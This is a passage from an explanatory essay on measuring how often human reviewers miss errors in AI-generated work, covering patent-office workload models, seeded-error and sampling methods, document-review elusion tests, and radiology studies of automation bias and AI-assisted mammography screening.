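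Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner the review time allotted at grade GS-7 would mean 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. By their rough calculation, the savings on later lawsuits would more than cover the extra pay. They also note that a backlog is much easier to see and measure than the quality of review, which may lead an agency to set the hours too low. In a proposal for the Hamilton Project, a US economic-policy initiative, they recommend giving examiners more time and limiting how often an applicant can file again for the same invention.

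### Compound growth against steady hiring

More time for examiners requires more capacity, while a limit on repeat filings holds down volume. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, the second kind of measure does far more good when volume keeps growing. Let the load W be V × L, and suppose that it grows by a fraction g each year. For example, 18% more items a year, each taking 10% longer to review, makes g about 30%. Capacity grows more slowly, because an institution that hires and trains people adds roughly the same amount each year, a fraction a of what it started with. If s is the ratio of capacity to load at the start, load catches up with capacity after t years, when

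$$(1+g)^t = s(1+at)$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$t\ln(1+g) = \ln s + \ln(1+at)$$

The left side rises by the same amount every year. On the right, only the last term rises, and it rises by less each year. If the growth lasts long enough, the left side therefore overtakes the right, no matter how much spare capacity the institution had or how many people it hires each year.

If an institution has twice the review capacity it needs and hires no one, a load growing at 30% a year fills that capacity in ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Doubling capacity again adds another 2.6 years. Adding a tenth of the original capacity every year extends the first 2.6 years to about 3.9, while cutting the growth rate to 15% instead extends them to about 5.

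The algebra is sound, but nobody has measured its inputs. *Flow-by-Flow* calls its throughput condition "an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity". Its evidence that volume is growing includes a finding that scientists who adopted language models posted 23.7% to 89.3% more preprints, but those are one-time jumps, not annual growth rates. The paper also reports that patent filings in Japan in December 2025 were 2.7 times the previous month's figure. The trade press linked this rise to AI drafting, but one month of data doesn't establish a trend. The paper has no direct evidence on whether each item takes longer to review than it used to. In the median run of its simulation, hiring alone fails after five years, but that result depends on assumed ranges for the inputs.

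The assumption most open to dispute is that review capacity grows linearly. AI can help reviewers as well as authors, and if it raises their capacity by a fraction h each year, load overtakes capacity only if g is greater than h. If load grows at 30% a year and capacity at 20%, an institution that starts with twice the capacity it needs runs out after about 8.7 years. If both grow at 30%, it never runs out. *Flow-by-Flow* treats AI assistance as a limited boost, and objects that an accountable person would have to verify the AI checker too. That needn't take her long, because testing a checker on a set of known errors takes about the same time whether it goes on to check a thousand items or a million.

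*Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a harder problem, in which hidden errors increase while the share of work that counts as verified holds steady. This can happen if the AI that checks the work has the same blind spots as the AI that produced it. The office would appear to have more capacity but would catch few of the errors that both systems make. Tests with known errors would reveal this only if someone had thought to include errors of that kind.

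*Flow-by-Flow* also limits the model to fields where mistakes can be severe, no mechanical check can settle what is correct, a person or organisation is accountable for the errors, and anyone may submit. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals meet these conditions. A hospital whose own staff use AI to help with diagnosis doesn't, because faster software doesn't bring in more patients. If the software saves the radiologist time on each mammogram, it lowers L and leaves V unchanged. An insurer likewise receives only the claims its customers make, whereas coding agents can produce changes for review as fast as a company will pay for them.

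Reviewers can run short of time even if the caseload stays fixed. A hospital or insurer that buys faster software may expect to pay for fewer hours of review. If it cuts those hours by more than the software saves, the time needed (V × L) can exceed the time available (C).

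## How can missed errors be measured?

An error that passes review looks the same in the records as correct work. *To Err Is Human (2025)* tested an AI program that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. To measure false alarms, the researchers took 60 papers in which the program had flagged something and judged all 316 flags by hand. Missed mistakes have no flags to check, so the researchers put 90 mistakes of their own into 15 papers and counted how many the program found.

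Reviewers' own estimates are a poor substitute for measuring what they missed. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2020) describe a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, they had found 20%. In a later experiment, most participants thought they had found 51–60% of the relevant documents, but the average was 7%.

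### Two rates that are easy to confuse

Say that an AI produces 10,000 items, 5% of them contain an error, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors and throw those items out. Of the 500 errors, reviewers remove 400, which leaves 100 among 9,600 approved items. The residual error rate is therefore about 1.04%. With p and d standing for the error rate and the detection rate, as before, the general formula is

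$$r = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

If the reviewers correct the faulty items, as in the earlier office example, all 10,000 go out and the rate is 1%. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on deciding which AI answers need review before release, proves a more general version, which divides by the share of items the reviewers let through. If the reviewers hold back 10% of all items, including some correct ones, the residual rate rises to 100 in 9,000, or 1.11%, even though they have missed no more errors.

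A residual rate of about 1% is little evidence of how well the reviewer performed, because an AI that errs in 1% of items would produce the same figure with no review at all. For this reason, *Auditing the Judge* recommends comparing residual rates only between methods tested on the same set of items. To calculate the detection rate from the residual rate, an organisation also needs the number of errors its reviewers caught. Here, reviewers caught 400 errors and missed 100, so the detection rate is 400 / (400 + 100), or 80%.

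### Seeded errors

The most direct way to estimate a detection rate is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. The reviewer must not know which items are tests, and someone has to keep the planted errors from taking effect.

Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, under invented names, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists in a hospital's breast-screening service. Half showed a cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of those 50, or 30%, and none reported recognising a planted case. With so few cancers, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 18% to 45%. Only one radiologist read each planted case, so the 30% is a rate for the whole practice. Because the study measured missed cancers, it doesn't show how often reviewers miss software errors. To measure that, researchers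 have to plant mistakes in the AI's own output, as one study of doctors answering patients with AI-drafted messages did.

Many airports routinely use seeded errors. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that adds pre-recorded images of weapons and bombs to X-rays of real luggage to give screeners feedback and measure their performance.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, in which case a detection rate measured with them would be too high. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had twelve AI models review computer-chip designs. In 504 reviews of designs with real AI-written bugs, the models missed 28. In 504 reviews of the same designs with planted bugs, they missed 9. This may be because a planted bug often changes one visible symbol, whereas the real bugs were in code that an AI had generated to look right.

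The gap was larger in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tested automated checks on an AI that turns questions into database queries. The checks held back at least 70% of every type of planted error, but only 43.7% of the AI's own wrong answers. Even the 70% figure overstates how well the checks detected errors, because they also held back about a third or more of the answers the researchers had left unchanged. The reviewers in both studies were machines, so the gap for human reviewers could be larger or smaller.

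Researchers can make planted errors more realistic. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), programmers with more than five years of Python experience couldn't reliably tell AI-planted bugs from natural ones. But a bug can look natural and still be easier to find than the average real bug.

The result also depends on which errors the experimenter plants. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one AI reviewer caught about 9% of the citation errors and 53% of the numerical errors planted in a set of astrophysics papers. Its overall rate of 41% would have been much lower if most of the planted errors had been citation errors. Most of the systems in that study also caught severe errors more often than minor ones.

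Finally, seeding can change the behaviour it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the trials. When the researchers added 50 test trials and gave feedback on each, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. When there were two possible targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the test trials. Seeding errors all year may therefore make an organisation's reviewers more alert, but perhaps only to the kinds of error it seeds.

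### Re-examining a sample of approved work

An organisation can look for errors that nobody thought to plant by having an expert examine a random sample of approved items from scratch. This estimates the rate of errors that remain after review.

Finding no errors in the sample still leaves room for many in the rest. If a share r of approved items contain an error, the chance that a random sample of n items contains none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the sample leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

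$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a sample of 300 items contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, so 100,000 approved items could still contain about 1,000 errors. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take a sample of about 3,000 items with no errors. *Counting the Bandages* applies the same rule to deciding when an AI's work can go out without review. Its drafting model made no errors in 140 briefs, which shows only that the error rate was probably below 2.1%.

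Rare errors make the detection rate even harder to measure. In Jarmak's example, 2% of items are defective, so an ordinary sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. One remedy is to sample risky items more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose an office has 9,000 routine items and 1,000 risky ones and re-examines 200 of each. If it finds 2 errors in the routine sample and 20 in the risky one, the raw error rate is 22 in 400, or 5.5%. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all items gives 1.9%.

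The expert who re-examines the work can miss errors too. In three studies that Grossman and Cormack cite, human reviewers found on average between 50% and 59% of the relevant documents. If an expert finds 60% of the errors in a sample and reports a rate of 1%, the true rate is about 1.7%. What the expert counts as an error can matter even more. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes that AI "scribes" had written from medical consultations. Changing only the standard of review raised the share of notes with a flagged error from 28% to 97%. A published error rate therefore means little without the examiners' rules. Random sampling also doesn't reveal an error that somebody has disguised well enough to fool the expert.

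### The elusion test in document review

Lawyers who must hand over relevant documents in a lawsuit often use software to rank the documents, so that people read only those most likely to be relevant. To check the result, many draw an elusion sample from the unread documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the share of unread documents that are relevant. Lawyers then use it to estimate recall, the share of all relevant documents that the process found.

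ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from an association of specialists in electronic document review, explains what this leaves out with a hypothetical collection of five million documents:

| Pile | Documents | Relevant in a random sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked not relevant | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
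| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

The usual calculation assumes the reviewers' decisions are correct and uses only the sample in the last row, which gives a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three piles lowers the estimate to 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. Most of the missed documents are in the middle row, which means a person read them and rejected them. An elusion test alone therefore measures what the software missed but doesn't count the relevant documents that human reviewers rejected.

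The same thing can happen in real cases. An ACEDS article quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which recall was 100% when estimated from an elusion sample, but 64% when an expert judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the process had sorted each document. Courts in two large US cases, one against Uber and one over insulin prices, refused to accept validation by elusion sample alone. The article's author has advised the plaintiffs' side in both cases, which gives him a stake in stricter tests but doesn't affect the arithmetic.

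A large sample doesn't fix the problem. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* describes the field's "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points. In a pile of four million documents, two percentage points is 80,000 documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors and commentators for presenting such margins as if they applied to recall. In the example above, chance variation in the elusion sample could move the 76% recall estimate by about six points either way, while leaving out the other two piles overstates recall by 39 points.

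### Later outcomes, appeals and public lists

Some missed errors are found later without anyone sampling for them. Breast-screening programmes can match the exams they cleared against cancers that doctors diagnose before the next screening. Radiologists then check the earlier images to see whether the cancer was visible. This keeps tumours that weren't there at the time out of the count, but the count still omits slow-growing cancers that haven't yet caused symptoms. Hindsight also affects this review. Evans and colleagues cite estimates that 10% to 35% of cancers are missed, depending partly on whether the reviewing radiologist knows about the later diagnosis.

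Outcomes also take time to appear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a proposal by Chan and colleagues that AI developers track, by severity, how many defects turn up in their work and how long each takes to surface. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these are lagging indicators. If a company changes its AI model every few months, the figures may describe a model it no longer uses.

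Appeals bring in a different bias, because the people affected choose which decisions get a second look. Imagine that an insurer refuses 10,000 claims, patients appeal 200 of them, and 120 appeals succeed. The reversal rate is 60%, but the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 1.2%, if every unappealed refusal was right, to 99.2%, if every one of them was wrong. The appeal data alone can't narrow that range. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 60% too high an estimate for all refusals, but some of them may be too ill to appeal or may not know that they can. A successful appeal can also rest on documents that the first reviewer never had. Appeals also don't reveal claims that the insurer paid by mistake, because nobody appeals those.

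Public lists of failures, such as databases of court cases involving invented citations, can't give a failure rate because they don't record how often people used AI. A list of 1,000 bad filings would mean a failure rate of 1% if lawyers had used AI in 100,000 filings, and 0.01% if they had used it in ten million. The list can also grow because more lawyers use AI, opponents check citations more often, or judges write about the problem more. It also doesn't show how many invented citations lawyers caught before filing, so it can't give a detection rate. But such lists are a good source of realistic errors to plant in a test.

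### Edit logs

Most software for reviewing AI drafts can record what the reviewer changed and how long she had the item open. These records are the easiest evidence to collect, and they cover every item. But not every edit corrects an error. A doctor may rewrite a correct sentence because she dislikes its tone. If a draft goes out unchanged, it may have had no errors, or she may not have read it.

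Bodkin and colleagues make a similar objection to the intervention rates that OpenAI publishes for its AI agents. A researcher may step in because she understood the code and saw a flaw, or only because a run failed, and the rate doesn't distinguish the two.

Review logs are more useful for showing that a check didn't happen than that it did. If a reviewer approved a 30-page file after four seconds, she didn't read it, whether or not it contained an error. When errors have been seeded in the files, logs can also help separate the ones she never looked at from the ones she misjudged.

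### Comparing two reviewers

When two people review the same work independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how much both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose reviewer A finds 40 errors, reviewer B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. B found half of A's errors, which suggests that B finds half of all errors. Since B found 30, the total should be about 60. In general,

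$$N = \frac{A \times B}{\text{shared}} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

Together they found 50 different errors, so about 10 got past both. With numbers this small, chance alone means the total could plausibly be anything from 50 to about 70.

The formula assumes that the reviewers find errors independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. Neither is likely. If the work also contained 30 omissions that neither reviewer could notice, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 90 and 40 errors would have got past both. Shared blind spots always push the estimate down in this way. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where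 Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

Public-health researchers face the same problem when they use the method to count cases missing from official registers. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, says that nobody can test the assumptions directly. Its registers probably weren't independent, because once the police and the labour inspectorate know about a death, the doctor who completes the death certificate probably does too. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because checking whether two are independent requires a third, but it found only one study that had used three.

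A simpler approach is to combine several reviewers' findings and treat the result as the full list of errors. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* did this with three people who were choosing studies for medical reviews. The method can show what one person missed and another found. For example, an earlier study cited in the paper found that people screening alone missed a median of 5% of the relevant studies, with a range from 0% to 58%. But the method doesn't count a study as missed if all the reviewers overlooked it.

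### Why laboratory rates may not carry over

Many studies of AI review are done in a laboratory, where researchers know every error in advance. To save time, they usually make errors far more common than they are in real work, which probably raises the detection rate. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

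Evans and colleagues found a similar gap among professionals. Nine months after the last planted case, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in the clinic. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were not too faint to see. They also raised more false alarms, 27% compared with 20%, though that difference could be due to chance.

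The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were being tested, and no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, so low motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses there. But the study can't rule out interruptions or a heavy workload as causes. Another experiment, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no increase in misses when lesions were rare, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

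There is no standard way to convert the rate of missed errors in a laboratory into a workplace rate. If an AI makes a mistake in 2% of its drafts and an experiment plants one in half of them, the experiment probably overstates the share of mistakes that reviewers catch at work. The lack of consequences in an experiment could make it understate that share, since a lawyer who faces no penalty for a bad citation may check it less carefully than she would before filing.

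### What a study should report

A study of how well people review AI output should report at least the following:

- The number of errors present, by type and severity, with an account of how the researchers established it and whether they planted the errors.
- The number of errors the reviewers caught. An error should count as caught only if the final version is right, since a reviewer may notice a wrong figure and replace it with another wrong figure.
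- The time spent on each item, from a clock and not from memory. *Counting the Bandages* notes that the software developers in one well-known trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.
- False alarms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI as a signal-detection task, in which the person has to pick out signs of trouble from everything else. A reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%. The AI reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* missed few bugs, but they also rejected about 22% of the correct designs.
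- The results of a comparison group that did the same work without AI, with the same blind check of the finished work in both groups.

*Counting the Bandages* reanalyses an experiment in which comparison with such a group showed that AI increased errors. Management consultants working without AI got a business problem right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Consultants with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% got it right. A study that reported only the time would have made AI look like a clear gain. AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives about 47 minutes, so AI saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes on average. The researchers had deliberately picked a problem that GPT-4 handled badly, so the result doesn't apply to consulting in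 general.

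## What does radiology show?

Radiology has the best evidence on how well professionals catch an AI's mistakes, because biopsies and later screenings eventually show whether most patients had cancer. Researchers usually report sensitivity, the share of patients with cancer whom the radiologist recalls for more tests, and specificity, the share of patients without cancer whom the radiologist clears.

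Both figures normally cover all patients. On cancers that the AI missed, though, the reader's sensitivity is her detection rate for the AI's misses, and on healthy women whom the AI flagged, her specificity is her detection rate for its false alarms. (Screening studies also use "detection rate" for the number of cancers found per 1,000 women, which is a different quantity.)

Radiologists also grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale from the American College of Radiology. Category 1 is negative, 2 benign, 3 probably benign, 4 suspicious and 5 highly suggestive of cancer. Category 0 means the radiologist needs more images, and 6 means a biopsy has already confirmed cancer. The step from 3 to 4 matters most, because doctors usually follow up a category 3 result with another scan and a category 4 result with a biopsy.

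### When the AI suggests the wrong category

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes below come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

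| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who copied every AI suggestion in the last 40 cases would have been right 70% of the time. If the table's percentages apply to those cases, only the very experienced radiologists did that well, at about 71%, while the inexperienced ones were right about 62% of the time. The inexperienced radiologists overruled some correct suggestions and accepted most of the wrong ones.

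The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so the fall from 80% to 20% compares different mammograms, and some of the radiologists might have misjudged the 12 with wrong suggestions anyway. Requiring the exact category is also strict, since confusing a 1 with a 2 changes nothing for the patient. Sánchez adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The study is good evidence that wrong advice can sway even very experienced radiologists, but it is not good evidence of how often this happens in a clinic.

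According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan had six breast radiologists each read 200 exams under three conditions, at least a month apart. The radiologists read unaided, then with an AI's recommendations, and then with the recommendations plus heatmaps, which show the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's original recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists.

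When the radiologists saw a shifted recommendation before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings, or 36%. When they gave their own opinion first, they still changed a correct answer to match the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180, or 34%. The 34% is stronger evidence of the recommendation's influence, because a reader who sees it first might have picked the same wrong category without it. With heatmaps, both rates fell to about 17.5%, though practice could explain some of the drop, since the heatmap session came last.

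These readers resisted about two-thirds of the wrong recommendations, but this isn't directly comparable with the much worse results in the table. Dratsch and colleagues counted a reading as correct only if the radiologist found the right category, whereas the Milan figures count only readings in which the radiologist adopted the AI's error. The Milan study was also small. The least experienced readers followed wrong advice in 41.7% of the cases where they saw the advice first, compared with 30% for the most experienced, but each group had only two people. Half of the exams showed a cancer, and all the readers came from one centre.

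A radiologist can also record the right finding and then act on the wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, the AI gave misleading estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases that the trainees put in the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's recommended care to fit the AI's estimate. An experiment that recorded only the category would have counted those cases as successful review.

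Wrong advice may be just as persuasive from a person as from an AI system. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as either an AI system's or a human expert's. Their accuracy fell by about the same amount under either label.

### When the AI leaves a cancer unmarked

The studies above gave radiologists a wrong answer to accept or reject. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when the AI fails to point out a cancer. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service (NHS), with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with marks from Lunit, a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the tool had got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy women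 it had flagged.

| Cases the AI got wrong | Readers alone | Readers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers: share the median reader found | 71% | 39% |
| False alarms: share the median reader cleared | 21% | 39% |

The median reader found about 10 of the 14 cancers that the AI had missed when she worked alone, but 5 or 6 when she used the AI. She did better with the AI on the 14 false alarms, clearing 5 or 6 of the women instead of 3.

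Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, is too generous in taking this to mean that radiologists handled the false alarms well, because with the AI on they still recalled 61% of the healthy women it had flagged. They caught 39% of each kind of AI error. Compared with reading unaided, using the AI made them worse at finding what it had missed and better at clearing what it had wrongly marked.

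One explanation is that a false mark gives the reader something to check. She can look at the marked spot, notice that the AI's score for it is low, and decide it's harmless. A missed cancer has no mark, so she finds it only if she searches the whole image as carefully as she would have without the AI.

Automation bias could also explain both results. Dismissing a shadow because the AI hasn't marked it is a mistake if the woman has cancer, but it spares her a needless recall if she is healthy. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose images carried three AI marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the AI, but only two did with it. The low scores, or the lack of marks elsewhere, could have reassured the other four.

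The eye-tracking data only partly explain how readers missed the cancers. On those cases, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Taib and colleagues, whom Hall quotes, attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort, but such a small change seems unlikely to account for a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and judged it harmless because the AI hadn't marked it.

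A narrower search can help if the AI usually marks the right places. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking study, found that radiologists using AI spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. Searching narrowly was a poor strategy in the test by Taib and colleagues, because the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and the set included only six healthy women for whom it had correctly marked nothing.

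That mix of cases limits how far the results apply to ordinary screening. The readers also had little experience with the tool, and all of them read without AI first, so fatigue or boredom in the second session could have added to the effect. But Taib and colleagues report that visual search changed only when the AI was wrong, which a general loss of interest wouldn't explain.

### Reviewing an AI's reading and a colleague's

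Checking another person's reading is hard too. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) compared this with checking an AI's reading in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms of 220 women after a first reader, either an AI or one of five other radiologists, had marked them. In half of the cases, the reviewers didn't know whether the first reader was an AI or a person.

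Across AI and human first readers, the reviewers found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%) and cleared 193 of the 394 false alarms (49%). They were much better at leaving correct cancer marks alone. They dismissed only 13 of 316, and all 13 came from the AI.

Given an equally wrong first reading, the odds that the reviewer ended up with the right answer were about twice as high when it came from the AI, mostly because reviewers overturned more of the AI's false alarms. Knowing who had done the first reading also helped. This is a useful corrective to the other reader studies, because these radiologists were more sceptical of the AI than of one another. But final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because it raised more false alarms than the reviewers could make up for. (One of the study's authors works for Hera-MI, which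 makes the AI.)

### What happened in real screening programmes

If radiologists catch so few of the AI's misses, one might expect AI to make screening worse. In the largest studies it didn't.

The strongest evidence is MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every exam. In the AI group, the software scored each exam's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that exams scoring 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one.

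*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. The table combines these results with the number of cancers found at screening, which Sánchez reports from an earlier analysis of the trial.

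| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44.2% less reading to do. AusDoc's headline claim that AI cut interval cancers by 12% is too strong, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial shows only that AI didn't raise the rate by as much as 20%, the margin the researchers had set in advance.

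The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, or 6.4 / 7.95 for the AI group. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. Yet screening with AI found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, while the interval cancer rate was only about 0.2 per 1,000 lower. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably wouldn't have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have caused harm, which would make them overdiagnoses. As Sánchez points out, the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

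*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of routine AI use that followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every exam, and each could choose whether to use AI. When at least one did, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did. Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. These figures adjust for which radiologists read the exam and how the AI had classified it, but the study wasn't randomised, and some of its authors work for Vara, which makes the software. In Denmark's national programme, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

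Part of PRAIM's gain came from AI checking the radiologists. The radiologist first read the exam without any marks. If she called it normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed her where to look again. Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 exams and accepted it in 1,077, and cancer was found in 204 of those. That is 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group, though the other radiologist might have caught some anyway. Because the software was checking the radiologist's judgment in these exams, the result is little evidence of how well people review AI.

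### How screening can improve while readers miss the AI's errors

A programme's sensitivity depends on the share of cancers that the AI flags (a), the share of those flags that the reader accepts (k), and her detection rate for the cancers that the AI misses (d):

$$S = ak + (1-a)d$$

Suppose a radiologist finds 75% of cancers when working alone and accepts 95% of the AI's correct flags when working with it. The table shows the share of cancers that she and the AI find together. The 71% and 39% come from the study by Taib and colleagues, and the other inputs are invented.

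| | She finds 71% of the AI's misses | She finds 39% | She finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI flags 85% of cancers | 91% | 87% | 81% |
| The AI flags 60% of cancers | 85% | 73% | 57% |

With the better AI, the programme finds more cancers than the unaided radiologist, even if she catches none of the cancers the AI misses. Because she is less attentive, she misses about 5 more cancers in every 100, but the AI's flags add more than that. With the weaker AI, the same loss of attention means the programme finds fewer cancers than it would without the software. At a detection rate of 39%, the AI has to flag at least 64% of cancers for the programme to find as many as the unaided radiologist.

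In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recalls that US clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of mammography software, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. He blames both the software and the way radiologists read mammograms alongside it.

d also depends on whether people and the AI miss the same cancers. If they do, d will be low even for a radiologist who ignores the AI. If they miss different ones, together they can find far more than either could alone, but more cancers are also missed when the radiologist becomes less vigilant. The evidence suggests that their errors only partly overlap. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation on 115,973 NHS mammograms, Google's AI flagged 25% of the interval cancers, which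 the original screening hadn't found. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, seven of the AI's eight misses were masses, while the human first readers' misses included four subtle asymmetries that the AI caught.

PRAIM gives a rough idea of d in practice. The software tagged 59% of exams in the AI group as normal, and radiologists could see the tag. They found 20 cancers among those 154,891 exams. In the comparison group, where radiologists didn't see the software's result, they found 25 cancers among the 107,164 exams it rated normal. At that rate, radiologists should have found about 36 in the AI group. The missing 16 may be cancers that they overlooked because of the tag. But the numbers are small enough for chance to explain much of the gap, and radiologists may have used the software more often for exams that looked easy. Even if the tag caused all 16 misses, they would be few compared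 with the 204 cancers found after an alert.

Trusting the tag was also usually right. Radiologists found cancer in only about one in 7,700 of the exams tagged normal in the AI group, and recalled 95 women for each cancer they found there, compared with about 7 in the AI group as a whole. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those exams, radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers in the AI group than in the comparison group, slightly below the 17.6% with human review. The calculation leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, because the study didn't report interval cancers.

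Readers can also reduce the benefit of AI by rejecting its correct flags. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a study of 50,000 women at two NHS centres, replaced the second radiologist with AI and had human readers settle disagreements in their usual way. The readers overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled its flags on some women whose cancer doctors diagnosed only later.

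MASAI and PRAIM are good evidence that radiologists and AI together can screen better than radiologists alone, but neither measured how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. A screening programme can accept radiologists missing many of those mistakes if the AI makes few of them and finds many cancers that people miss. This doesn't apply when a reviewer's main purpose is to stop a rare but disastrous error, because good average results can't make up for missing one.

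### Checking a drafted report

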